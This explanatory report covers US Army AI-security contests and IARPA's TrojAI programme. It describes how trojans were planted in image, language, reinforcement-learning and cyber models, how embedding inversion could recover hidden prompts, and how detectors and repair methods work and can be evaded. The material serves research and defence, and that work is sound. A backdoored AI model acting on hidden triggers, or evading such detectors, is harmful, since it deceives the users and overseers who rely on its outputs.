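Protopia AI says the product "eliminates plaintext exposure" while a model is running. That claim could be true even if an attacker can recover much of the text. The embeddings have to keep enough information for the model to answer the question, and another model might be able to turn that information back into words.

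An attacker with access to the transform could test this by feeding it thousands of known sentences, training a model to turn the resulting embeddings back into text, and then trying that model on embeddings from a server. A useful test would measure the share of words recovered at several privacy settings, including names and numbers, because a single place name could matter more than the rest of a report. Nobody outside the company appears to have published such a test of Stained Glass Transform.

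*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) includes this kind of test for a related method, which hides a table $H$ of a model's internal vectors by mixing its rows with a matrix $A$ to produce $U = AH$. If the values in $H$ followed a normal distribution, infinitely many pairs of $A$ and $H$ could have produced the same $U$. But real text has patterns that an attacker might learn to exploit, so the researchers trained an attack model with about 60 million parameters to predict the original rows from the mixed ones. Their results don't apply to Protopia's method, because they were testing their own, which disguises data differently.

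WWT describes protection for the prompt but not for the model's answers. A summary of a secret report is usually secret too, so a buyer would need to ask who can read the answers.

Stained Glass Transform is not designed to stop attacks that make a model give wrong answers. It has to preserve the meaning of the text for the model, so it would probably preserve an injected instruction too. A trojan in the model would still be in the weights. The transform's random variation might disrupt some triggers or evasion attacks, but this would need a separate test with adaptive attacks.

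Protopia's win was still consistent with the contest's rules, because one topic in the U.S. Army's bidding instructions included tools to stop AI systems from leaking sensitive information.

### Checking labels, components and performance

Quartus Engineering's Data Audit Tool uses "zero-shot" machine learning to look for faulty labels. The term generally means that a model trained on broad data can label new examples without training for that specific task. The tool could compare the model's labels with those in the data set and flag disagreements for a person to check.

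The tool might catch the mislabelled photographs used to plant the military-patch trojan in IARPA's example, because a general model would probably identify the people labelled "civilian" as soldiers. It would help less if the attacker poisoned the data with correctly labelled images, or if the labels distinguished between two similar tanks that the general model couldn't tell apart. The tool also needs access to the training data.

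Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) explains that the Army wanted an AI bill of materials, a detailed list of the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model, along with their supply-chain relationships. The security research firm proposed a tool called ModelInspector, which creates this list and analyses it for signs of data leakage, susceptibility to attack and data drift (a growing mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use).

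If researchers find a trojan in a public model, for example, the Army could use these lists to find every system built from that model. The lists are much less useful against a trojan that nobody has discovered, because the supplier would list the compromised model under its ordinary name. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, similarly say that existing documentation, including model cards and software bills of materials, rarely provides verifiable evidence that a model is secure.

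While the second contest was under way, Young Bang, the Army acquisition official behind the contests, backed away from demanding these lists. Firms had objected that they could be burdensome to prepare, as Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024) reports. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* describes the replacement, a "baseball card" of key facts about each vendor's AI, with the Army building up its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data. ModelInspector might still produce a partial list from a finished system, but reconstructing a full record of the training data would be difficult for any tool. In August 2026, Latent AI still complained in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* that vendors didn't have to disclose this information to the government. The company sells AI to the military, so it isn't neutral, but its complaint is consistent with the Army's 2024 decision.

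Striveworks entered Valor, which stores the results of model tests so that users can compare models and look for weak spots. Valor can use metadata, such as the weather in each photograph, to calculate a model's accuracy under specific conditions. For example, if a detector classified 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, but only 20 of the 50 that showed snow, its accuracy would be 95% overall and 40% in snow.

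The same method could show that an adversarial patch works better at close range or in bright light, but someone would first have to make the patch, photograph it and add the photographs to the test set. An evaluation store can help people analyse an attack only if the test set includes it.

### Contracts after the prizes

The first contest offered up to $8 million in SBIR contracts. Public sources don't show how much of that the Army spent, and they list no award under the contest's topic number, A244-P006. The Army may have awarded contracts without publicising them. If it kept to its original schedule, work would have started around November 2024 and finished by about May 2026, but no public source describes a delivered prototype.

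Adding up the finalists' SBIR contracts would overstate what the Army contest led to. For example, *Navigation Warfare Situational Awareness with AI/ML*, an entry in inknowvation's database of SBIR awards, lists a $1,924,875 contract for BlueRiSC, a finalist in the first contest. The amount is close to the contest's $2 million ceiling, but the customer is the Navy and the work concerns navigation warfare.

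Two follow-on contracts from the second contest are public. Dynamo AI (2025) announced a direct-to-Phase II contract in December 2025, 14 months after the final. The firm will develop tests for Army models and guardrails (controls on what a model accepts or produces). It also plans automated stress tests for data leaks, invented answers and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Dynamo AI doesn't say whether these tests will include adaptive attacks.

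In January 2026, Striveworks announced a Phase II contract for model testing and credited it to the firm's showing in the contest. Neither Striveworks nor Dynamo AI said how much its contract was worth. The contest's rules capped such contracts at $2 million each, so the two are probably worth no more than $4 million together. Both announcements describe future work. The contracts could run for 18 months, and Dynamo AI's might not finish until mid-2027.

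The law authorising SBIR was due to expire on 30 September 2025, before either announcement. Firms sometimes announce a contract long after signing it, so the dates don't show whether the expiry delayed these awards. It is also unclear whether the expiry delayed contracts for the other ten winners.

Protopia AI (2025) announced a $1.25 million follow-on SBIR contract with the US Air Force in August 2025. Air Force programmers want to use language models to help write software without exposing their code in the prompts, and the firm will demonstrate Stained Glass Transform for this purpose. No Army contract for the product appears to be public. The Air Force contract suggests that somebody in the armed forces wants the product, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can recover the code.

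Latent AI has a better-documented contract, but it predates the xTechScalable AI contests. Latent AI and Enveil, a privacy technology firm, won the part of the 2023 xTechPrime contest linked to Project Linchpin. Volkwine reports that the wins led to two SBIR contracts worth almost $4 million in total. Each firm worked with a large contractor, Latent AI with Booz Allen Hamilton and Enveil with RTX, which may have made it easier to fit their products into Army systems.

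### The #DefendAI framework and Project Linchpin

The Army wanted the products for a wider effort to adopt commercial AI. In May 2024 it presented #DefendAI, a plan for deciding how much protection each AI system needs. According to Breaking Defense, weapons and tactical systems would need protections tailored to each use, accounting software and public websites could share standard protections, and isolated or internal systems would need only light ones.

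Bang told firms that two topics of the second contest, risk management and testing, would contribute to the scheme. The Army also planned to ask industry for comments from about July 2024 and to keep revising the scheme.

By December 2024 the scheme was called the AI Layered Defense Framework, and an Army office led by Swanson was still building it. Swanson's *The Calculus of Caution* (2024) describes a toolkit for program managers, the officials responsible for acquiring particular systems. They would use it to assess the risks of their own AI and look up suitable protections. All systems would get the basic layer of protection, and the most critical would get two more.

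It makes sense to spend more on protecting a drone that chooses targets than on an app for finding lunch. Swanson also says the Army was interested in ways to detect trojans before deployment. But self-assessment lets program managers partly decide which layer a system belongs in, and a manager who needs to deliver on time has a reason to choose a lower one. The May 2024 version also treated isolated systems as low risk, which could cause problems. Disconnecting a system from a network makes it harder to break into, but a trigger can still activate a trojan that was already in the model when it arrived.

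The Army doesn't seem to have published anything on the framework's status since then, so it is unclear whether program managers use it or whether the toolkit includes any contest winner's product.

Project Linchpin, the Army's AI pipeline, is better documented. It also sets standards and procedures for using companies' AI, initially in intelligence and sensor systems. Its direct users are mostly the firms and Army offices that build, test and buy models, while soldiers use the results. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Army spent nearly $10 million of SBIR money on five small firms aligned with the project, and it expected to award $45 million for the project in 2025.

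Small firms could also join Project Linchpin without winning either AI contest. Seekr (2025), which was not a finalist in either, announced in May 2025 that it would work with the project under an SBIR contract for AI agents. That September, Bharat Patel, who led the project, said its latest contest would help prepare for Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's effort to give commanders and soldiers a shared digital picture of the battlefield.

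This programme may be the most likely way for a winner's product to reach soldiers. Striveworks says its wider AI platform already supports the programme. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army has requested $4 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year. The article also describes a field experiment with tanks, snipers and infantry tablets, in which some soldiers lost access to parts of the system when connections failed and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. These were problems of reliability and training, which an experiment can expose without anyone attacking the AI.

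### The contests that followed

The Army's next large AI prize was the $2 million xTech AI Grand Challenge of 2025. The Army sought tools that check data automatically, create additional training examples or pick out the features a model should learn from. It gave the $500,000 first prize to Ozni AI for a tool that combines data and puts it into a common form. Latent AI won $75,000 and R-DEX Systems won $25,000; both had been finalists in the earlier contests.

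Data-checking tools could catch clumsy poisoning along with ordinary mistakes. *xTech AI Grand Challenge*, an announcement of the rules, describes a testing round between the white papers and the final demonstration. If the Army followed this plan, it could have planted poisoned examples in the test data, but its account of the results doesn't mention poisoning.

Other xTech contests have had less to do with protecting AI from attack. ARC won a prize in 2025 for a sensor that helps soldiers detect drones, after a live experiment in Germany. AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026) covers a contest for humanoid robots. One xTechIgnite topic was AI that helps officials evaluate contract proposals, according to GrantExec's *AI Enabled Source Selection for Contract Proposal Evaluation*. None of these contests was for defences against adversarial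 attacks, though the Army may have run another prize for them since 2024.

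## TrojAI: how an open contest for detecting trojans was run and scored

Unlike the Army's contests, TrojAI gave every entrant the same test. Entrants submitted software that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan, and NIST ran it on models the entrants had never seen.

Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) describes the draft plan, a programme of about 24 months to produce software that could scan roughly 1,000 image classifiers a day without human help. IARPA presented the programme to possible bidders in February 2019 and called for proposals in May. Work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans while keeping the models useful. The evaluators were still issuing new test models in December 2024, and Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026.

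### Why IARPA tested finished models

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals issued with IARPA, explains why the programme did not concentrate on cleaning training data. A modern training set can contain a billion items collected from the public, too many for anyone to check. Developers also often adapt models they find online, and a trojan in the original model can survive the adaptation. A vendor may be malicious, compromised or careless, and someone could alter the model in storage or on its way to the customer. In all these cases, the customer can still inspect the finished model.

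Detectors could read a model's weights and code and run the model on data. In some rounds they also received a few inputs without triggers. The call ruled out using training data or logs, comparing the model with a copy known to be clean, asking a person to judge, and trying every possible trigger. An agency might be able to do some of these things, so TrojAI's test was in some ways harder than a real inspection.

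The contest was also easier because the call excluded inventing new trojans that evade detection, although the evaluators could adopt any that other researchers published. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, and they list adaptive triggers as future work.

### The funded teams and the evaluators

IARPA lists four main contractors, or performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They worked with researchers at several universities, including Purdue, Indiana and Boston. The testing partners were NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST ran the test computers and the public leaderboard.

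Although the leaderboard ranked the funded teams, the U.S. Army Research Office told them that they were not competing against each other and should share code, hold weekly meetings and move through the stages together. "Contest" is therefore a slightly misleading word for their work.

The evaluators neither built nor sold the detectors, so the scores on the hidden tests are independent of the competing teams. The final report's broader judgements are less independent because evaluators, funded teams and IARPA staff wrote it together.

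### One round from start to finish

For the first round, which opened in 2020, NIST trained 1,200 image classifiers to recognise invented traffic signs. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), the agency placed the signs on photographs of roads, used three common model designs and planted trojans in half of the models.

NIST divided the models into three groups. It released 1,000 as a training set, labeled to show which contained trojans, so that anyone could use them to develop a detector. It kept 100 for the hidden test and another 100, the holdout set, for a later check.

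An entrant then packaged a detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and the other software it needs, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to an isolated virtual machine, cut off the internet connection and ran the detector on the hidden models. NIST posted the score on a public web page but shared the detailed logs only with the team. Entrants could first test their container for bugs on a small sample of public models.

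Reese and colleagues decided against having NIST send the hidden models to the teams and ask for answers. This would have been easier for everyone, but researchers could have examined difficult models by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that worked automatically.

The call allowed 24 hours for the first 100 models, or about 14 minutes each. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) announced 288 test models and a 36-hour limit, or 7.5 minutes each if a detector examines them one at a time. A method that needed a day per model would have failed here, though it might have been acceptable to an agency buying one important system.

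#### Why there were two hidden sets

Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they could adjust a detector's settings repeatedly and keep the changes that raised its score. After dozens of attempts, the detector might fit the 100 test models unusually well without being any better at finding trojans in other models. The holdout set was a check on this because teams received no regular scores on it.

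NIST announced the first holdout results in August 2020, in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020). Four teams had met the target on the test set, but only two of them met it on the holdout set. The other two missed by less than NIST's margin of error, about ±0.12, so they may have been unlucky. NIST then began publishing the hidden models so that other researchers could use them.

From September 2022, NIST kept several rounds open at once and automatically ran each test submission on the public training models as well as the hidden test models (Majurski, 2022, *Leaderboard Updates*). A detector that scored much better on the public models than on the hidden ones had probably learned details peculiar to the public set. NIST also released fewer training models in later rounds, because an agency is unlikely to have 1,000 labelled examples resembling the model it wants to check.

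### What the evaluators planted

Over the whole programme, the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The totals below come from adding up the datasets that Reese and colleagues list.

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Language tasks before large language models | 6 | 6,882 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |
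| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Cyber security | 6 | 2,568 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 |

Large language models make up only 1% of the collection, mainly because they are expensive to produce. The biggest had 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not test the much larger models that leading companies sell.

In the image rounds, the evaluators added a trigger to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. The first triggers were coloured polygons on a traffic sign. Later ones worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. Detectors designed to search for a small patch had difficulty with these filters. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make the model miss an object, report one that wasn't there or put an object's bounding box in the wrong place. One model found every zebra in a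 photograph except the one with the trigger on it, much as an attacker might hide one truck from a drone.

The language rounds used words and phrases as triggers. Some early trojans in large language models were too easy to find. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model would complete its own trigger with "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase had appeared so often during poisoning. The evaluators then planted subtler behaviour, such as answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement for a fictional product.

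The evaluators trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to cross a grid without stepping in lava, but reversed the rewards when a trigger appeared. In one version the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, which made the agent walk into the lava. In another simulation, a wheeled vehicle normally avoided an obstacle but drove towards it when other objects flanked or followed the vehicle. An enemy could plausibly arrange such a trigger in the field without touching the vehicle's sensors or software.

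Most of the cyber-security models classified PDF files, Android apps or network traffic as harmless or malicious. The evaluators altered some of the harmless training examples for these models but left the labels correct, so checking for wrong labels would not have revealed the changes.

#### Problems with making a fair test

A model that keeps confusing two signs may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Even a good model may have weaknesses that an evasion attack can exploit, and from outside these look much like a trojan. Evaluators therefore tried to build accurate models that resisted ordinary evasion attacks, but false positives were a problem throughout. According to Kulp-McDowall, concerns about them were one reason the contest moved directly from the second round to the third, in which NIST added adversarial training to the models.

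How the evaluators trained the models also affected how hard the trojans were to detect. Where possible, they started each model from random weights, so even two clean models differed greatly. This was too expensive for large language models, so they adapted existing public ones. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for odd changes from the original model. Attackers may well adapt public models too, but a detector that relies on the original would be less useful when a vendor keeps that original secret.

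### How NIST scored detectors

The first official measure was cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better. Let $y_i$ be 1 if model $i$ contains a trojan and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability the detector gives. Over $n$ models the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

The table shows what one answer adds before averaging.

| Detector's answer | Loss if there is a trojan | Loss if there isn't |
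|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 1.00 | 0 | Infinite |

A detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5 therefore scores 0.693 but provides no information about whether a model contains a trojan. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the score only slightly if the answer is right, but worsens it greatly if the answer is wrong.

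Two detectors that make the same mistakes can get different scores. Suppose each is right about 90 of 100 models. If one always outputs 0.9 or 0.1, it scores 0.33, while one that outputs 0.99 or 0.01 scores a worse 0.47. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1. They spent a lot of time on such adjustments, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans.

#### The target

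The U.S. Army Research Office set a goal halfway between guessing and a perfect score of 0. When half the models have trojans, guessing scores 0.693, so the target was 0.347. NIST used 0.3465 as the limit in the first round. A detector that is right 89% of the time, and always reports 89% confidence, would just meet it. That was a reasonable research goal, but an agency might not want to deploy a weapon after a check that is wrong about one time in nine.

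The call also proposed stages in which only 2% of models had trojans. A detector that always gave a 0.02 probability of a trojan would then score 0.098, and the target was 0.049. About half the models in the collection have trojans, so it can't contain many such rounds.

The share of a detector's warnings that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of models that have trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If half of 1,000 models have trojans, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only 20 do, it catches 18 and flags 98 clean models, so about 16% of its warnings are correct. Most real suppliers presumably don't plant trojans, so an agency should expect results closer to the second case.

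#### Area under the ROC curve

NIST eventually made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main measure for detection. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more likely to contain a trojan than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For example, a detector gives three trojaned models probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks eight of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model correctly, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so adjusting them without changing the order no longer improved the score.

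However, an AUC doesn't give the user a threshold for rejecting models. A detector that gives every clean model 0.2 and every trojaned one 0.3 has a perfect AUC, but a user who set the threshold at 0.5 would accept every trojaned model. To choose a better threshold, an agency would need labelled models similar to the one it is checking.

Small test sets make either measure less precise. One round for large language models had 12 test models. If six had trojans, there were only 36 pairs of trojaned and clean models, and each pair ranked in the wrong order would lower the AUC by almost 0.03. NIST's *Results*, a documentation page, cautions that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset used and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

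### How NIST scored repairs

In the repair rounds of 2024, NIST gave each entrant's software a model, sometimes with a little data, and the software returned an altered model. It could also add a filter for incoming data. NIST then measured how often the trigger still worked and how well the model did its normal job, and combined the two in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

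ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 95% to 19%, the first fraction is 0.8. If accuracy also falls from 80% to 76%, the second is 0.95, and fidelity is their product, 0.76. Because the fractions are multiplied, an entrant can't win by leaving the model unchanged, which gives a fidelity of zero.

For large language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so a ruined model that answers at random still scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the damage also stopped the trojan completely, the unusable model would still receive a fidelity of 0.42. In the last repair round, two entries left models with MMLU scores of about 25% and 23% and received fidelities of 0.30 and 0.22. The leaderboard also listed the separate results, which are a better first check for a buyer.

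Fidelity also measures only the trigger that the evaluators planted. A user wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't calculate the attack success rate before or after a repair.

### How open the contest was

NIST was still looking for entrants in September 2023, when ExecutiveGov reported that anyone able to build a trojan detector could enter. But Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to involve the research community more than they did. They don't say how many outside teams entered, and neither IARPA nor NIST appears to have published a count.

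A first-round team called Cassandra-XF was probably an outsider. It came fourth of the four teams whose detectors went on to the holdout test, with a loss of 0.414 against 0.225 for the winner, IceTorch. Its name matches that of a detector in *Cassandra* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), whose authors worked at the University of Central Florida and the University of Western Australia. Neither university appears among the funded institutions in the final report. Fourth is the best placing that anyone can attribute to an outsider with some confidence from public records. Other outsiders may have done better, but NIST didn't say which teams it was funding, and names such as IceTorch don't identify an institution.

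Outsiders are even harder to find in the last repair round. Of the seven entries on its leaderboard, at least four have names that suggest funded teams, and another has the same name as the sample code NIST gave entrants.

The work required to enter may explain some of this. The Army's contests required only a white paper, but TrojAI required working software that could run unattended on someone else's computer. Entrants had to name a contact at an institution, and finding a fault in a container could take several rounds of uploading and waiting. For an official score in later rounds, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on new models. The funded teams had money for this work. According to the call, the funders expected to support 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, along with 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers each year. The published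 rules mention no cash prize for anyone else.

The datasets probably reached more people than the leaderboard did. Researchers could download them and test a method without registering or packaging anything, and Reese and colleagues report that people around the world used them to develop new methods. NIST also released 28,235 spare models, warning that some might be poorly trained. Such work spreads knowledge about trojans, but once the hidden models are public, a good score on them no longer comes from a hidden test.

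## How the TrojAI detectors and repair methods work

Most TrojAI detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis compares a suspect model's parameters with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that flips the suspect model's answers. Some repair software does not require proof that the model has a trojan.

### Weight analysis

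Planting a trojan usually changes a model's weights, but nobody knows in advance which changes to look for, so the teams trained classifiers to find them. A team takes a hundred or more models that NIST has labelled as clean or trojaned, computes the same measurements for each, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. To check a new model, the team computes those measurements for it, and the classifier returns the probability that the model has a trojan.

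The International Computer Science Institute's team calculated the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, how widely the weights varied, and several measures of how strongly the layer amplifies its input. Reese and colleagues point out that such software never has to run the suspect model, so a team can use similar code for malware detectors and road-sign classifiers. It is also usually fast. The institute's software assessed all the models in one reinforcement-learning round in about ten minutes, though it needed 34 hours for an object-detection round in which it extracted many more measurements.

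*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that trojaned models from an image round did not have larger weights than clean ones, even though a small trigger has to outweigh everything else in a picture. The average weight sizes of the two groups overlapped so much that a detector using them alone would do no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each block of weights separately classified 64% of the models correctly. The weights therefore do contain traces of a trojan, but these are spread across many small differences that mean little individually.

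#### The linear method, step by step

The detector that Huster and colleagues built multiplies each selected weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If $w_k$ are the suspect model's selected weights, and the coefficients $c_k$ and the constant $b$ come from training on the labelled models, the probability of a trojan is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_k c_k w_k\right)}}$$

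The hard part is selecting the weights. A model may have hundreds of millions of them, while a team has at most a few hundred labelled models. With that many weights to choose from, a classifier could separate the labelled models perfectly by coincidence. The researchers narrow them down as follows:

1. If the models all started from the same public model, subtract that model's weights, which leaves only the changes from later training.
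2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that all blocks are on a similar scale.
3. Train a separate classifier on each block, test it on labelled models kept out of its training, and keep the 25 best blocks.
4. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 weights that individually do most to separate clean models from trojaned ones.
5. Use these 1,000 weights to learn the final coefficients.

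In the fourth step, a weight that is usually lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is usually higher, because its coefficient can be negative.

#### Why the order of neurons matters

The method assumes that weight number 417 does the same job in every model, which is often false. Consider a tiny network with one input and two hidden neurons, where $r$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

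$$f(x) = 3\,r(2x) + 1\,r(5x)$$

Swapping the neurons gives $1\,r(5x) + 3\,r(2x)$, which always has the same value as before. But the first-layer weights have changed from (2, 5) to (5, 2) and the second-layer weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Ten neurons can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, and the network behaves identically in all of them. A network that starts training from random weights can end up in any of these orders, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons afterwards without affecting the trojan.

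Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the numbers in each block. Both versions of the tiny network then become (2, 5) and (1, 3). But sorting discards the connections between neurons. The network $1\,r(2x) + 3\,r(5x)$ also becomes (2, 5) and (1, 3), even though it outputs 17 for an input of 1 and the original outputs 11.

Whether sorting helps depends on the models' starting weights. For one set of road-sign classifiers trained from random weights, it raised the detector's AUC from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. For one group of TrojAI models adapted from a shared public model, it lowered AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because the models' neurons had kept their original order and sorting only destroyed information.

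SRI International's team tried to learn useful measurements that don't depend on order. If a formula for three weights must give the same result in any order, it has to treat them all alike. Up to squares and products, the only possibility is

$$g = a + b\sum_i w_i + c\sum_i w_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2$$

This has four numbers to learn, compared with 13 without the restriction. The team used more elaborate sums of this kind to build neural networks that can process whole tables of weights. These networks needed so much memory for large layers that the team usually fed them histograms of the weights instead.

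#### What weight analysis requires

The linear method generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same design as the suspect model. It also assumes the new trojan leaves traces similar to those in the labelled examples. An attacker who knows the detector can adjust a trojaned model's weights to resemble a clean model's, and ordinary compression can change weights in ways that look like a trojan or hide one.

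Larger models are generally harder to check. If a network has far more capacity than its main job needs, a trojan can consist of tiny changes to thousands of weights, whereas in a network with little spare capacity, it has to disturb weights the main job depends on.

The University of California San Diego's team developed a test that uses labelled models only to set its threshold. A trojan that sends every triggered image to one label makes the last layer treat a very wide range of features as evidence for that label, which tends to increase the label's weights. Suppose the weights for each of five labels add up to 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 9.2. The test divides the gap between the two largest totals, 4.9, by the whole range, 5.4. The resulting ratio of 0.91 suggests that the last label is an outlier. The test is very quick, but it is poorly suited to detecting a trojan that affects only one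 type of vehicle.

No form of weight analysis reveals the trigger. The user gets only a probability that the model contains a trojan, and has no picture or phrase to try on the model to confirm it.

### Trigger inversion

Making a clean classifier label pictures of every kind of vehicle as an ambulance usually takes a large change to the pictures. A trojan creates a shortcut, so a small trigger is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) tests for such shortcuts by searching for the smallest change that works for each label.

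Let $x$ be an image, $d$ a pattern of colours and $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where it is 0, the image stays the same. For a suspected target label $t$, the software looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)x + m d),\,t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first part is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to label $t$. The second part adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large patches. The software starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and improves them step by step. An enemy designing an adversarial patch for a truck would do the same, but the defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting patches. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of images.

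#### A small example

Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and a trojan makes it label any vehicle with a certain sticker as an ambulance. The search produces these mask sizes, roughly in pixels (the numbers are invented).

| Label | Smallest mask found | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Car | 105 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Bus | 110 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Tank | 92 | 5 | 0.4 |
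| Tractor | 88 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Motorcycle | 101 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Ambulance | 14 | 83 | 7.0 |

The median mask size is 97, and the median of the distances from it is 8. The anomaly index is each distance divided by 8 × 1.4826, and the constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flagged any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2. The ambulance label scores 7.0, so the software reports a trojan and gives the user the 14-pixel pattern. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely affects them. With a mean and standard deviation, the tiny mask would inflate the standard deviation, and ambulance would score only about 2.2.

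This calculation can't flag a classifier with two labels. With only two masks, both are equally far from their median, so each has an index of 0.67, no matter how small one of them is. The model in IARPA's example, which sorts people into soldiers and civilians, would always pass. A defender could instead compare the masks with those from models known to be clean. SRI's TopoTrigger does something similar. It finds possible trigger patterns and trains a classifier on their shape, colour and effectiveness.

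The pattern the search finds may differ from the attacker's. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and the search found a slightly smaller patch in the same corner. In two face-recognition models trojaned in another way, it found patches less than a sixth the size of the originals and in different places. These patches still activated the trojans, so they were good evidence of tampering, but a guard looking for them might overlook the real trigger.

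#### False alarms and missed triggers

Some clean models also have shortcuts. *Neural Cleanse* flagged the right label in a trojaned model that recognised 1,283 faces, but it also wrongly flagged 23 others. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case where the reconstructed "trigger" for the label "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, which a classifier could reasonably label that way.

Purdue University's Ex-Ray tries to remove such false alarms. It identifies the internal features that normally separate two labels, then checks whether the suspicious pattern mostly changes those same features. For example, a pattern that makes a model label a van as an ambulance may just be a red cross. If the pattern mostly changes the features that distinguish real ambulances from vans, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles a feature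 of the target.

The search can also miss a trojan because the mask and pattern describe only certain triggers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) explains that methods built around a fixed patch fail on triggers such as a change in the whole picture's style. Their FeatureRE method also searches the model's internal features, where many different pixel changes may have the same effect. *BEAGLE* (2023) finds that an inversion method that works for one kind of attack may fail for another if the defender doesn't know the trigger's form.

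#### How the search grows

For the model with 1,283 faces, the *Neural Cleanse* search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early on unpromising labels reduced this to 1.3 hours. But a trojan may affect only one person's face, so that the trigger makes the model identify Alice as Bob without changing how it identifies anyone else. Checking every ordered pair of people would require about 1.6 million searches, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each.

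Purdue's K-Arm divides computing time among labels more efficiently. It works on one label for a few steps, then chooses the next based on how small each label's mask is and how fast it is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a label whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen later. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods.

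The search is much larger for object detectors because the software has to choose which object the trigger affects, what the model should mistake it for, where to put the patch and which of many candidate boxes to change. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the ten-minute limit.

Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first uses some clean images to pick the most suspicious pairs of labels. For each pair, it briefly tries to change all the candidate boxes at once, then concentrates on those where confidence in the wrong label rises most. It also considers only polygonal patches. This saves time and suits physical stickers on vehicles, but a defender relying on it has to assume the attacker used a polygonal patch.

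### Searching for words

Software can search for a trigger in an image by changing a pixel's color slightly and checking whether that helps. Text can't be adjusted this way, because a small step from "river" toward "bridge" doesn't produce another word. Trying every combination is impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 2.6 × 10²² five-token triggers.

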